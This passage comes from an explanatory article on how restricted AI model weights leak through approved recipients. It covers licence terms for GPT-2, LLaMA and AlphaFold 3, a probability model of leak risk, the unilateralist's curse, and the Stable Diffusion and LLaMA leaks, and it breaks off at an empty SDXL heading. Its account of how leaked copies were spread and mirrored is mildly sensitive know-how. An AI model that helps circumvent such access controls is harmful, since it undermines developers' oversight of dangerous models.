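# Leaks of AI model weights by people given restricted access

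## Model weights, restricted access and what counts as a leak

A leak of model weights happens when someone who received an artificial intelligence model's files in confidence puts them on the open internet or lets them get there. Developers, the organisations that train models, sometimes give these files to researchers, outside testers, governments or early customers without publishing them. The recipients promise not to pass them on, but each has the complete model, so one broken promise is enough to make it available to anyone. The standard example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta meant for researchers and governments and that appeared on the message board 4chan in 2023. In *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, Al-Sibai writes that someone with early access most likely leaked it.

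### What the file contains

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed sequence of steps, and produces a score for every word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them on an enormous amount of text until the predictions are good. The weights store what the model has learned. The architecture, the plan of the steps, takes up very little space by comparison.

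In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) treats them as the product of everything spent on computing power, data and improvements in method during training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that expense, but still needs the model's architecture, which a skilled person may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, of which four make about three words). At that rate, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Prices have changed since 2024, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that it could still be large.

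The size of the file follows from how many weights there are and how much space each one takes. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes. For a model with 65 billion weights:

65 billion × 2 bytes = 130 billion bytes = 130 GB

Quantisation shrinks this by storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 different values and four bits only 16, so quantising to 4 bits means moving every weight to the nearest of 16 permitted values. The model loses some quality along with the precision. Four bits are half a byte, so the same model now takes:

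65 billion × 0.5 bytes = 32.5 billion bytes, or about 33 GB

Real files are slightly bigger, since most methods also store a scaling factor for each small block of weights. File size affects who can use a copy. A model of 130 GB needs data-centre hardware to run at a reasonable speed, while 33 GB fits across two consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists quantisation for cheaper use among the things that anyone with the downloaded weights can do without the developer's help.

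Over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second, copying 130 GB of weights takes just under three hours, and copying 33 GB takes about three quarters of an hour. The most capable models are larger. RAND assumed files that reach terabytes, and one terabyte would take about 22 hours to copy at that speed. RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender, because a very large outgoing transfer is easier to notice or block. That is reasonable when a thief has to move the file out of the developer's own data centre, but size offers much less protection against a recipient, because the developer has deliberately sent them the file.

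### Why nobody can take a copy back

As long as a model runs only on machines its developer controls, the developer can monitor its use, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its refusals and pass on the result, and the developer may never find out.

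Deleting the copies a developer can find does not restore its control over the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, acknowledges that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take models down, which significantly hinders casual users. Motivated users can still get the file from anyone who stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. The review discusses weights that developers published deliberately, but the same reasoning applies to leaked weights. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of risks for people who write safety standards, state that a developer can no longer decommission a model after either a release or a leak.

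A partial exception is a model trained to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. *Structured access* (2022), which examines ways of letting people use a model while limiting what they can do with it, describes methods for training such models. The file alone would be of little use to a stranger. But a recipient who is supposed to run the model on their own machine also needs the key, and can pass on both. *Structured access* calls control over locally running systems "an uphill struggle".

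### Where restricted release sits on the scale of access

Developers can keep a model secret, publish everything about it, or choose something in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges these choices on a scale of six levels, based on how developers announced their systems between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Do outsiders get a copy of the weights? |
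|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | No |
| Gradual or staged | More access at each stage, over months | GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months | Depends on the stage |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney | No |
| Cloud or API (a channel through which other software sends requests) | Queries from their own programs, sometimes retraining | GPT-3 | No |
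| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | Yes |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM | Yes |

The important division for leaks is between the fourth and fifth rows. In the first four rows, the developer can end a user's access by closing an account.

Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice. A developer can open a hosted model, an API or a download to the public, or gate it by selecting who gets it. Only the fully open level cannot be gated, by definition. A restricted release is therefore a gated download. It falls at the same level as a download open to anyone, and recipients may have exactly the same files as the public would, but under different terms. The newer scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is finer, with seven levels, but all its levels with downloadable weights describe weights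 available to the public, so it has no separate level for a release to a selected group.

Solaiman considers gating a downloadable system unreliable as a technical mechanism. Researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer cannot fully monitor whether somebody shows a screen to a colleague, lends a password or sends the weights to a person who was never approved. She does not call gating ineffective, however, because it still makes sharing harder.

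Restricted access can delay the spread of a model's weights and limit the number of holders for a while, but it gives no assurance about who will have them in a year. While only the approved recipients have the weights, an outsider has to know one of them and persuade that person to break a promise, and many will fail or not try. Once a single copy is public, outsiders no longer face that obstacle.

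At least one developer decided that restricting access offered too little protection. Bloomberg trained a language model for finance, partly on its own archive of news and company filings, and kept the weights to itself. *BloombergGPT* (2023), the paper that describes the model, explains that people who hold a model's weights can extract significant stretches of its training text, so releasing the weights might amount to giving away the archive. It adds that sharing the model only with selected researchers would not rule out a leak. Bloomberg was unusual in needing to protect its data as much as its model, but any developer whose training data contains something confidential faces a similar risk.

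### Why developers hand over weights anyway

Weak access restrictions are a reason for developers to keep every model on their own machines. Gipiškis and colleagues name three groups who still get weights or access to them: researchers, businesses that try out an early version before building products on it, and red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults before the public does.

Testers can do a great deal through an API, but they need more access to answer some questions. For example, an outside tester who can only send text and read replies cannot find out how easily a determined person could retrain the model to drop its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions full access for auditors before release as one way to catch problems early. A developer considering open publication, meaning release of the weights to everyone, has a particular reason to want this,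 since no later correction will reach all the copies.

Research on a model's internals requires the weights. A scientist who wants to know where a model stores a fact, or what happens when a layer is removed, has to read and alter numbers that a chat window doesn't show. Solaiman notes that hosted access limits outside research and that downloadable models support it better. Restricted release appeals to developers who want this research done without making the weights public.

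Some customers have to run the model themselves. A hospital may have rules that keep patient records inside its own network, and a ministry may refuse to send classified papers to a company's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists control of sensitive data as an advantage of openly published models, because users can run them on their own devices. A customer with a private copy under contract has the same advantage. The developer also has a commercial motive to provide such a copy, because it can charge for a model that it has not given away.

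These reasons do not prove that a recipient always needs a movable copy. RAND argues that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted read access to all of them, and that interfaces which resist copying could serve instead. That argument is strongest for routine queries and weaker for a scientist who does not yet know which weights will matter, or a customer who will not let its data leave the building.

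### What makes it a leak

People use the word "leak" for almost any escape of a model. Gipiškis and colleagues use it in one entry for authorised people who share weights without permission, and in another they write of weights leaking through a security breach. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a broken promise and a break-in call for different precautions. In that sense a leak meets three conditions:

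- the developer, or someone acting for it, lawfully gave the recipient access to the weights;
- the terms of that access forbade passing them on;
- the weights became public by or through the recipient.

If the terms of access don't forbid sharing the weights, a recipient who uploads them is only redistributing them. A leak also requires that the weights become public, so a researcher who privately gives a copy to a friend has breached the terms but not leaked the weights. Gipiškis and colleagues would count this as unauthorised access, but the developer still has only a small number of holders to deal with. If the friend then posts the weights publicly, the breach becomes a leak, and the word "through" in the definition is meant to cover such chains. It is harder to classify a case in which a thief copies the weights from a recipient's poorly secured server. The weights got out through the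 recipient, but the recipient may not have broken the terms unless they also required keeping the weights secure.

Four other events resemble a leak closely enough to cause confusion. Theft by outsiders involves no permission at all: intruders breached NovelAI, a service for generating stories and pictures, in October 2022, and by the end of November its developer Anlatan (2022) was demanding that GitHub remove pages through which people were distributing its model and code. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is hard to square with NovelAI, unless the count takes in only the leading general-purpose models.)

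Accidental exposure is the developer's own mistake. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic released about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error. The error exposed code rather than weights, but a similar one could expose weights.

Distillation means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The new model has different weights, and the original weights file is not copied. According to the same OECD entry, Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of distilling its Claude models through large networks of accounts.

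An access leak lets others use a model without moving its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos, a model that it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them worked as an outside contractor. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic told reporters it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. As in a leak of weights, somebody with legitimate access appears to have let others use the model. But the model was still on machines that Anthropic or its suppliers ran, so they could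 still cut off access.

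## What recipients agree to, and why the risk grows with their number

After a developer gives someone the weights of an unreleased model, a contract is the main thing that keeps the recipient from sharing them. These contracts vary a good deal. OpenAI negotiated terms with research partners for GPT-2 in 2019, Meta asked LLaMA recipients to click a button in 2023, and Google DeepMind uses an online form for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules. The person who agrees to the contract is not always the person who has the weights, and that affects the consequences they would face for a breach.

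### OpenAI's agreement for GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the larger versions, the largest of which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) names the four organisations that OpenAI allowed to study the model during the staged release that followed. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was testing it for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was working on detecting its output.

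An appendix to their report summarises the contract. The licence was free and covered only internal research on language processing, and each partner's copy listed the uses OpenAI had approved for that partner. The partner could not provide the model to any third party, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission. Without the ban on derivative works, a partner could have published a retrained copy of GPT-2, which would give strangers most of what the original could do.

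The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and submit a written report at the end. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, which gave researchers some protection against a developer that might want to suppress an unflattering result, although OpenAI judged what counted as unsafe. The review applied to papers and would not have stopped anyone from uploading the weights.

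The contract sharply limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited, so a partner that leaked the model could owe whatever damages OpenAI managed to prove. Solaiman and colleagues mention extensive negotiations with prospective partners. The liability clause may have been one reason for them, because few university lawyers will readily accept unlimited liability.

The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period, and either side could end it sooner on 30 days' notice. OpenAI could also end it if the partner committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days of a written warning. This standard clause works well for a breach like a late report, but a leak can't be fixed.

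So an organisation, such as a university, signed the agreement, and its researchers used the model. If one of them had leaked it, the university would have been liable first, and the researcher would have had to answer to the university as their employer. That gives the university a strong reason to watch who has the file. It is less clear how much the arrangement deters a researcher who expects nobody to find out.

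The number of copies is also unclear. OpenAI signed an agreement to provide the model "and/or" gave the partner an interface for generating text from it. Solaiman and colleagues do not specify which partners received the model itself, so up to four organisations may have held the largest version's weights.

There is no sign that any of them leaked the model. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of that size. When it published the full model in November, it described this as the planned last stage and mentioned no leak. The arrangement seems to have worked, but it was an easy test. It had to last for less than nine months, and secrecy mattered less over time, since by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

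### Meta's licence for LLaMA

Meta dealt with far more people. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said that Meta would grant access case by case to academic researchers, to people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and to industry research laboratories. Applicants filled in a form. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reports that Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests by July 2023, but does not say how many it approved.

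The software company Wind River hosts a copy of Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*. Recipients accepted it, either personally or on behalf of an employer, by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software. Those who accepted for an employer also warranted that they had the authority to bind it, which many doctoral students do not have. When a researcher accepted personally, the person who made the promise also held the file, and in that respect Meta's arrangement was tighter than OpenAI's.

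In another respect the licence was much looser, with no flat ban on sharing. It allowed the recipient to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" solely for non-commercial research, and required anyone who distributed copies to enclose the licence and a copyright notice. But the licence was also personal, and the recipient could not transfer or sublicense it. The text can be read as letting a researcher give a copy to a colleague who accepted the same terms, or as requiring the colleague to get Meta's approval first. On the first reading, case-by-case approval did little to limit access, because every approved recipient could admit others.

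Posting the LLaMA weights on a public message board probably still breached the licence. Recipients could not help any third party use the software commercially, for military purposes or for surveillance, and anyone who publishes the weights gives them to people who will do all of these. But recipients made no plain promise not to publish the weights, so LLaMA fits the definition of a leak less neatly than its fame suggests.

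The licence ended automatically if the recipient breached it. The recipient also had to cover Meta's losses, including lawyers' fees, from claims connected with the recipient's use of the model or violation of the licence. The licence did not require recipients to store the weights securely, report a lost copy, or delete the file when the licence ended. Losing permission to use the weights would hardly punish someone who had already uploaded them under a false name. The duty to cover Meta's losses could be ruinous, but Meta would have to identify the person responsible to enforce it.

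Terms like these do restrain people who have a reputation and an employer to protect. After LLaMA leaked, Stanford researchers who had retrained it into a model called Alpaca withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, calls it ironic that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rules while bad actors used the leaked copy.

### Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3

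Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Anyone can download the code, but applicants must request the weights. On the request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, they give their name, country, work email address and a web page showing that their non-commercial organisation exists. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days.

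Google's terms explicitly forbid recipients to publish the weights or share them outside their own organisation. Recipients may also use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. Someone who finds a leaked copy hasn't signed the contract and so isn't bound by it, but the rule makes clear to a law-abiding laboratory that it may not use such a copy.

Google also did more to identify a leaker. Each file contains a fingerprint, an identifier unique to one form submission, and Google tells applicants this before they receive anything. Google may also keep the form and time-stamped download records to investigate violations, even after the recipient deletes their Google account. Meta seems to have collected information for a different purpose, since Hugging Face's *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, a page that appears to copy the opening of Meta's form, tells applicants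 that their details will be used only to assess eligibility.

Universities differ in who holds a copy of AlphaFold 3. Boston University tells each user of its computing cluster to request a personal copy, and to answer "No" when Google's form asks whether they intend to give other researchers in the organisation access. The University of Hong Kong's *AlphaFold 3* page has the same rule. According to the University of York's *AlphaFold 3* page, users there agree to the terms on a form and then join an access group on the university's cluster, so they apparently share one copy. Google apparently accepts both arrangements, since it asks about shared clusters. But if a copy leaked, the identifier would point to one person at Boston and probably to a whole group of users at York.

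The file is small, about 1 GB according to Boston University. Uploading it over a 100-megabit connection would take 80 seconds, compared with three hours for LLaMA's largest version.

Google doesn't apply these rules to all its biology models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), which covers a model that interprets DNA sequences, lets users redistribute the weights, even publicly, if they include the terms and keep to the non-commercial conditions. Uploading the weights under those conditions would therefore not be a leak. A user who loses the right to the model must still delete every copy, and Google can seek a court order against a breach without proving actual damage.

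### The arithmetic of many recipients

Suppose that each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. One recipient keeps the promise with probability 1 − p. All n of them keep it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for any of these models. The table shows the result for three values that seem possible.

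| Recipients | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the risk of at least one leak is roughly n times p while that risk is small, so doubling the number of recipients about doubles it. As the number grows further, the risk rises more slowly and approaches certainty. At p = 1%, a leak becomes more likely than not with the 69th recipient.

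If Meta approved only one in a hundred of those 100,000 requests, it had 1,000 recipients. To keep the chance of a leak below 5% with that many, p would have to be below about 1 in 19,500, which is roughly 200 times lower than 1%. It is hard to believe that any application form selects people that well.

The formula also shows that the GPT-2 partnerships prove little. With four recipients and p = 10%, which would be an alarming rate, there is still a 66% chance that nobody leaks. Even with p = 50%, nobody would leak about one time in 16. If some partners never had the file, the partnerships are even weaker evidence.

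### What the formula leaves out

It uses the same p for every recipient, although some are more likely to leak than others. If four recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 20.3%, nearly all of it from the fifth. Developers presumably begin with people they know and trust, so p is likely to rise as the list gets longer, and the later rows of the table may understate the risk.

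The simple formula also assumes that recipients leak independently, but they may all use the same storage service with the same flaw, or all feel the same temptation when a model becomes famous overnight. If there is a 10% chance that such a shared cause arises, it gives each recipient a 10% chance of leaking, and nobody leaks otherwise, then each recipient's overall chance is 1%, as before. But with 100 recipients the chance of a leak is now about 10%, compared with 63% under the simple formula, and adding another 900 hardly changes it. If leaks came mostly from shared causes, cutting the number of recipients from 1,000 to 100 would achieve little, and the developer would do better to work on the causes.

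A leak probability of 1% also needs a time period, such as a month, a year or the life of the model. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights per year, 100 recipients who keep them for two years have an 87% chance of producing at least one leak. Contracts that expire, as OpenAI's did, therefore reduce the risk, provided that recipients really delete the file. It also helps if the weights need to stay secret only for a limited time. OpenAI needed its partners to keep quiet only until November 2019, after which a leak would have revealed nothing.

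The most serious omission is probably the number of people covered by each signature. If four partner organisations each give ten researchers and administrators access to the file, 40 people have it. With p = 1% for each person, the chance of a leak is 33%, compared with 3.9% for four people. To estimate the risk, a developer should count everyone who can read the file, but a contract signed by a university does not include that number. OpenAI's approved uses and four-weekly updates would at least have given it some idea of who was working on what, while Meta's licence had no reporting.

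### When the recipients mean well

p may reflect carelessness, spite or a wish for attention, but a group of recipients can produce a leak even if every one of them is honest and cares only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general case, in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it would do good. The step then happens more often than it should, because it takes only one person who overestimates its benefit.

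An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, sets out a model. Publication has a true value, V, which nobody knows. Each holder's estimate is V plus a random error, and a holder publishes if the estimate is above zero. Let V be −1, so that publication would do harm, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of the estimates within 1 of the truth. A holder then favours publication only if their error is greater than +1, and this happens 16% of the time. For five holders, the chance that at least one favours it is:

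1 − 0.841^5 = 58%

The leak formula also applies here, but p now comes from errors of judgement. With four holders the chance is 49.9%, and with 20 it is 97%.

Each holder is less likely to make this mistake when the harm is greater, but the chance that at least one does rises with the number of holders. If V is −2, the chance is 2.3% for a single holder, 11% for five and 90% for 100.

No holder in this model is selfish, and the group isn't biased towards publishing, since errors in both directions are equally likely. The average opinion of a large group would be very accurate, but it has no influence on what happens because the most enthusiastic member decides. The paper compares this to an auction in which the bidder with the highest estimate of the item's worth wins, and so tends to overpay. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the same comparison,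 noting that everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action can't be undone. Publishing weights can't be undone, so if ten people hold a model, it stays private only as long as all ten keep choosing not to publish it.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a general "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They also discuss how to put it into practice.

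The holders could first share information with one another, which might resolve their disagreement. The paper concedes that this takes time, that people may not know who else is in the same position, and that they often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Recipients of a restricted model are badly placed to try it. OpenAI's report named both Cornell and Middlebury, so each could learn of the other, but an approved LLaMA user had no obvious way to find the others.

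A holder can also correct for the problem alone. Their decision to publish matters only if all the others have decided against it, in which case theirs is the highest estimate in the group and is probably too high. The paper calculates how high an estimate should be before a holder publishes, assuming the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each holder should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two holders, or above 1 when there are four. In the earlier example with V at −1, using this threshold lowers the chance of a harmful publication by at least one of four holders from 49.9% to about 9%. The paper also raises the objection that people don't reason like this. They are poor at such calculations, and the value of publishing a model does not come as a single number.

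A penalty in a contract can have much the same effect without any calculation. A holder who expects to be penalized for a leak will publish only if the benefit to the world looks large enough to justify the penalty. The penalty deters only holders who expect to be caught, so Google's announcement about identifiers may deter more people than Meta's broader threat to recover its losses.

The remaining option is deference, in which the holders keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else. The paper sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest member of the group decide would remove the bias, since one arbitrary person is equally likely to err in either direction. The paper recommends deferring to existing laws and institutions instead, partly because the tallest person may have poor judgement. A non-publication agreement is also a form of deference,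 with the developer making the decision. The developer may have poor judgement too. It may gain commercially from keeping the AI model private, which would bias its judgement in a way that the random errors in the paper's mathematical model are not biased.

A deeper objection is that the model produces a curse because it assumes that publication is harmful. If V is +1, at least one of five holders will almost certainly publish, which is the right result. Under deference, the single decider would have a 16% chance of wrongly refusing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. In the paper's own historical case of a published secret, staff at the *Progressive* magazine in the late 1970s pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and printed it, believing that secrecy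 kept the public out of nuclear policy. The paper leaves open whether they were wrong.

Sensible people thought openness was better for LLaMA. *Runaway LLaMA*, for example, concludes that openness creates more benefits overall than restricted release. The unilateralist's curse therefore can't establish that any particular leak did harm. But it does mean that a developer should expect some recipients to disagree with its decision in good faith, and that with enough recipients, one will disagree strongly enough to leak the weights. A developer who screens applicants only for bad intentions will miss that person.

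### Connor Leahy and the GPT-2 replica

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own version of the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it, with free computing time from Google. Leahy had never received anything from OpenAI under restrictive terms, so publication would not have been a leak. But he believed he could single-handedly overturn OpenAI's decision, which put him in the position that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

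He did what they recommend and asked people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum discussion named after Leahy's later essay, quotes his account of what followed. Three people from OpenAI talked with him for about an hour. He found them open and respectful, and learned that the company had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced that he should hold the model back. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then argued that it did not much matter whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous, because one day somebody would build something that was, and by then researchers would need a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Six days after his first post, Leahy announced that he would not publish the model, though he still stood by most of what he had written in favour of publishing it.

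Leahy sacrificed less than it seemed. He reported in an *Addendum* to the announcement that his model was far worse than OpenAI's. On two standard tests of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and 8.63, while his version scored 43.79 and 109.47. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. But he thought that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model, and that publishing it would undermine his message.

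Some commenters in the forum discussion were sceptical. One called the gesture purely symbolic and suspected that a flattering hour with well-known researchers had influenced Leahy more than their arguments had. They also guessed that he would have published out of spite if the arguments had come with insults. Others pointed out that the friendly hour had not changed his decision. Both sides could be partly right, and either way developers have reason to talk politely with people who disagree with them.

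Persuasion has to succeed with every holder, though, and it didn't. In August 2019 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University trained their own replica of the 1.5-billion-weight model and put the weights online. They wanted others to build on it, *OpenGPT-2* explains, and according to Solaiman and colleagues they also wanted to show that replication was feasible. The release probably did no damage. When OpenAI published the original less than three months later, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. But withholding the model could work only if every group able to build one agreed to hold back, and Leahy's restraint delayed a public replica by about two months at most.

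## How the known leaks happened

Connor Leahy and the group at Brown had to train their own versions of GPT-2 because none of OpenAI's partners gave the original away. From 2022, people posted the developers' own files. The best-known cases are Stable Diffusion in August 2022, LLaMA in March 2023, SDXL 0.9 in summer 2023, Miqu in January 2024 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Miqu is the only one of these cases in which the developer publicly blamed someone who worked for a recipient. The sources of the other leaks have only been inferred, and Llama 3.1 may not have come from a recipient.

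### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates images from text. Stability AI, a London start-up, developed it with researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich, and planned to release the weights in two stages. On 10 August 2022 it opened the model to researchers, who could download the weights from Hugging Face once approved, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. More than 10,000 beta testers were also using the model, but apparently through a hosted version that gave them no copy of the weights to leak.

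Before the second stage began, somebody posted the weights on 4chan. The simplest explanation is that an approved researcher downloaded the file and posted it there. But nobody seems to have publicly identified the person, and several organisations helped make the model. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Runway, the Munich research group and two open research organisations, LAION and EleutherAI, as developers alongside Stability AI. If a member of one of those teams posted the file, it was an insider's disclosure rather than a leak by a recipient.

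The date of the leak is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database gives 17 August, five days before the public release, which Willison (2022) dates to 22 August in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Solaiman puts the leak 12 days after hosted access began, which matches the database's date if hosted access began on 5 August. Counting 12 days from the research release on 10 August gives 22 August, when anyone could download the model legitimately. Solaiman may have counted from an earlier opening of the hosted version, or she may have mistaken the public release for the leak.

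The earlier date isn't firm either. The database entry rests on a single TechCrunch article and also covers the fake celebrity pornography that 4chan users made with the model, so 17 August could be the date of either event. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, and should have been well placed to know. If the file came from the research release, the leak must have happened in the 12 days between the two stages, but it is hard to date more exactly.

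Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" in the TechCrunch article, which Mind Matters (2022) quotes. He stressed that the company was working on safety measures, including a filter that tries to detect and block offensive images. The leak did not stop the public release. Delaying it would have achieved little, because Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 GB of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, so people who found the file on 4chan could run it immediately. Solaiman concludes that developers who release a model in stages need to build in safety measures and prevent leaks during the staged release. If a developer plans to finish its safeguards between two stages, a leak may take away that time without warning.

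### LLaMA

Meta began taking applications for LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and sent each approved researcher a download link. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user called "llamanon" posted the model as a torrent on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 pm Indian time on a Thursday. People downloading a torrent pass the parts they have to one another, so no central server has to store or send the file. Llamanon chose a thread where hobbyists tried out chatbots for role-play, so the post reached people who already wanted a good language model at home.

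That Thursday was 2 March, six days after Meta's announcement. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the torrent to Friday 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives the same day for the link. Time zones do not explain the difference, because it was still Thursday in Europe and America when llamanon posted. Friday may be when most people noticed the leak.

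Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Outsiders can suggest a change to a project there by sending a pull request, which the project's owner can accept or reject. This pull request was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". It included the Google form through which Meta took applications, which Analytics India Magazine interprets as a dig at the approval process. A second pull request offered another torrent, with an alternate set of weights. People who visited Meta's project page could now find the leaked copy there.

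Llamanon had mistakenly left a working download link in the torrent, apparently the one that Meta had sent to the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who writes online as shawwn (2023), started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found the link among the files that had already arrived. He used it to download the models directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, and was experimenting with them within about half an hour. He then announced the link on Twitter, and Meta shut it off within two hours, at around two in the morning. Presser then took 90 minutes to put a complete copy on a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare.

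He chose that service because it charges nothing for downloads. Most storage companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded. The four LLaMA models totaled 235 GB, according to the notes to shawwn's download script. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, each complete download would have cost him about $12, and a thousand of them nearly $12,000. When Presser described these events, his announcement had more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had got the models through him.

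LLaMA therefore leaked in two steps. Llamanon probably broke an agreement with Meta. Presser had apparently made no such agreement, but he turned a slow download from a message board into a fast one that needed a single command. He acknowledged that using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal, but expected Meta to leave people alone to protect its reputation among researchers. He also argued that the torrent "isn't going anywhere", so his own view of the leak hardly mattered. Anyone who hosts another copy can make the same argument and be nearly right, but together these copies make the model far easier to get.

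Presser thought the benefits would outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. He pointed out that people had also called the largest GPT-2 dangerous, and no widespread harm had followed. He may well have been right about LLaMA. But he conceded that letting anyone experiment with such models might become dangerous within ten years, though he doubted it would happen as quickly as most people believed. If it does, the people holding a copy will have to judge for themselves when the models have become too dangerous to share.

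Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson wrote that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices. The company sent takedown requests to websites but kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers.

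Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all". He argued that the public still had little access, while every malicious actor who looked for the model could get it. That is a little too harsh, because a hobbyist could use the torrent as easily as a criminal.

The public still does not know who llamanon was. Some people suspected a Meta employee. Presser thought an approved applicant was more likely because the link was the kind Meta sent to applicants, and he assumed Meta could look it up in a list, but he was guessing at how Meta's system worked. Analytics India Magazine states that Meta had included a unique identifier to track down leakers, but it gives no source. Even a traceable link would identify only the application it was issued for, and an approved researcher could have forwarded it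 to someone else. Meta doesn't seem to have announced whether it investigated or what it found.

### SDXL 0.9

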